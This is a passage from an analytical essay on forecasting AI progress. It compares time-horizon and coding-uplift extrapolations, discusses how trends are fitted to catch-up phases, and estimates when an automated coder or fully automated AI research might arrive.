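| AI Futures Project, December 2025, Kokotajlo's settings | About 5.5 months at first, then faster | Automated Coder in 2029 |
| Same, plain exponential | Constant doubling time | 2034 |
| Same, plain exponential at the recent pace | About 4 months | 2030 |
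| AI Futures Project, April 2026, Kokotajlo | About 4 months at first, then faster | Mid-2028 |
| Same, Eli Lifland | About 4.5 months at first, then faster | Mid-2030 |

The April dates moved for several reasons. Besides shortening the doubling time, Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed, at 80 percent reliability, from three years to one.

### Fitting a trend to a catch-up phase

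A catch-up phase is easy to mistake for the start of an explosion. Suppose a doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction q of the time before. Then n doublings take

$$T\,\frac{1-q^{n}}{1-q}$$

If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would take 36 months, and the horizon would become infinite in November 2029. Early data showing doubling times falling from 7 months to 3.6 could fit this curve, but they could also fit a single shift from a slow rate to a temporary fast one.

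Kokotajlo considered that reading in December 2025 and leaned against it. He pointed out that progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, although nobody had a theoretical reason to expect them to go to infinity. Large increases in RL would explain all the speedups. Because RL could not keep growing at that pace once it took up most of training compute, he expected growth to start returning to its long-run average around then.

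A forecaster can also remove the jump before fitting a trend. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead did this in August 2026, when they moved from time horizons to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The part above 1 had grown twelvefold, doubling about every two months. But the later survey followed the release of Mythos, which scored well above Anthropic's long-term trend. Recalculating as though Mythos had been on trend lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months, and Kokotajlo then used 5 months to allow for other researchers' doubts.

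In one simple version of the forecast, uplift is 2 in August 2026 and an uplift of 20 is needed for an Automated Coder. A 5-month doubling time then gives 21 months, or about May 2028. The uncorrected 2-month doubling time would give April 2027.

### When the expected slowdown does not come

The opposite mistake is to assume that nothing will replace an input that has run short. Kokotajlo leaned toward this assumption, without fully adopting it, when he expected a slowdown. By April 2026, new models had continued the fast trend, and he moved his forecast date for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier.

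Other forecasters also underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) and the general public made predictions that were furthest below what happened. AI experts did better, but their predictions were still too low. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

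Some independent forecasters also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress, *AI 2027*, and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They later raised that estimate to about 75 percent. Todd's 18 months fall entirely within the fast period, so the forecasters who scored best over those months may not be the best at predicting the period's end.

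Cotra's forecast of 24 hours by the end of 2026, a little above the old trend, is a good example of hedging between rates. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she judged it much too conservative because of METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, although the 95 percent interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, the best public model was at 27 hours, close to her original forecast, though on different tasks.

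### A successor that may already be here

Forecasters who expect the fast pace to last usually name a successor to RL scaling, and in 2026 the leading candidate was AI that speeds up AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relied mainly on METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland's team took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

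On a logarithmic scale, that leaves a factor of only about 1.15 for everything else, including reasoning RL. If METR is right, the end of cheap RL growth would do Anthropic little harm.

The forecasters now expect an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Even if progress only continued at its recent speed, a simple extrapolation gives a date of July or September 2027, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in its assumptions. They give the next step, AI that can do all white-collar work, a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

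Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. The model may have been wrong, as Lifland's team thought. METR's estimate may also be too high, and Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking most of the evidence behind it.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes some of the recent speed-up to progress getting easier, for example through RL. Anyone who doubts that AI contributed much has to attribute more of the speed-up to this. Davidson thinks a doubling of speed already rules out the strongest claims that research would stall for lack of compute. Weaker versions could still be true, because a shortage of compute for experiments could start to slow research later, and some algorithms may help only in larger training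 runs. A forecaster who extends the 2026 pace assumes that neither problem will slow progress soon.

Giving a successor a probability avoids having to treat it as certain or impossible. About two and a half years passed between InstructGPT and the first reasoning model. If such gains arrived at random with that average spacing, the chance of a new one within a year would be

$$1 - e^{-1/2.5} \approx 33\%$$

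If the current gains run out in a year, a forecaster would put about a third of the probability on the fast date for year-long tasks, October 2028, and two thirds on July 2029 or soon after, since a successor could still arrive late. The one-third figure relies on a single interval between gains, which is very weak evidence for the average spacing. Average spacings of one to five years would give chances from 63 down to 18 percent. The forecaster should raise the one-third figure to the extent that AI-assisted research is already contributing, and METR has tried to estimate that contribution.
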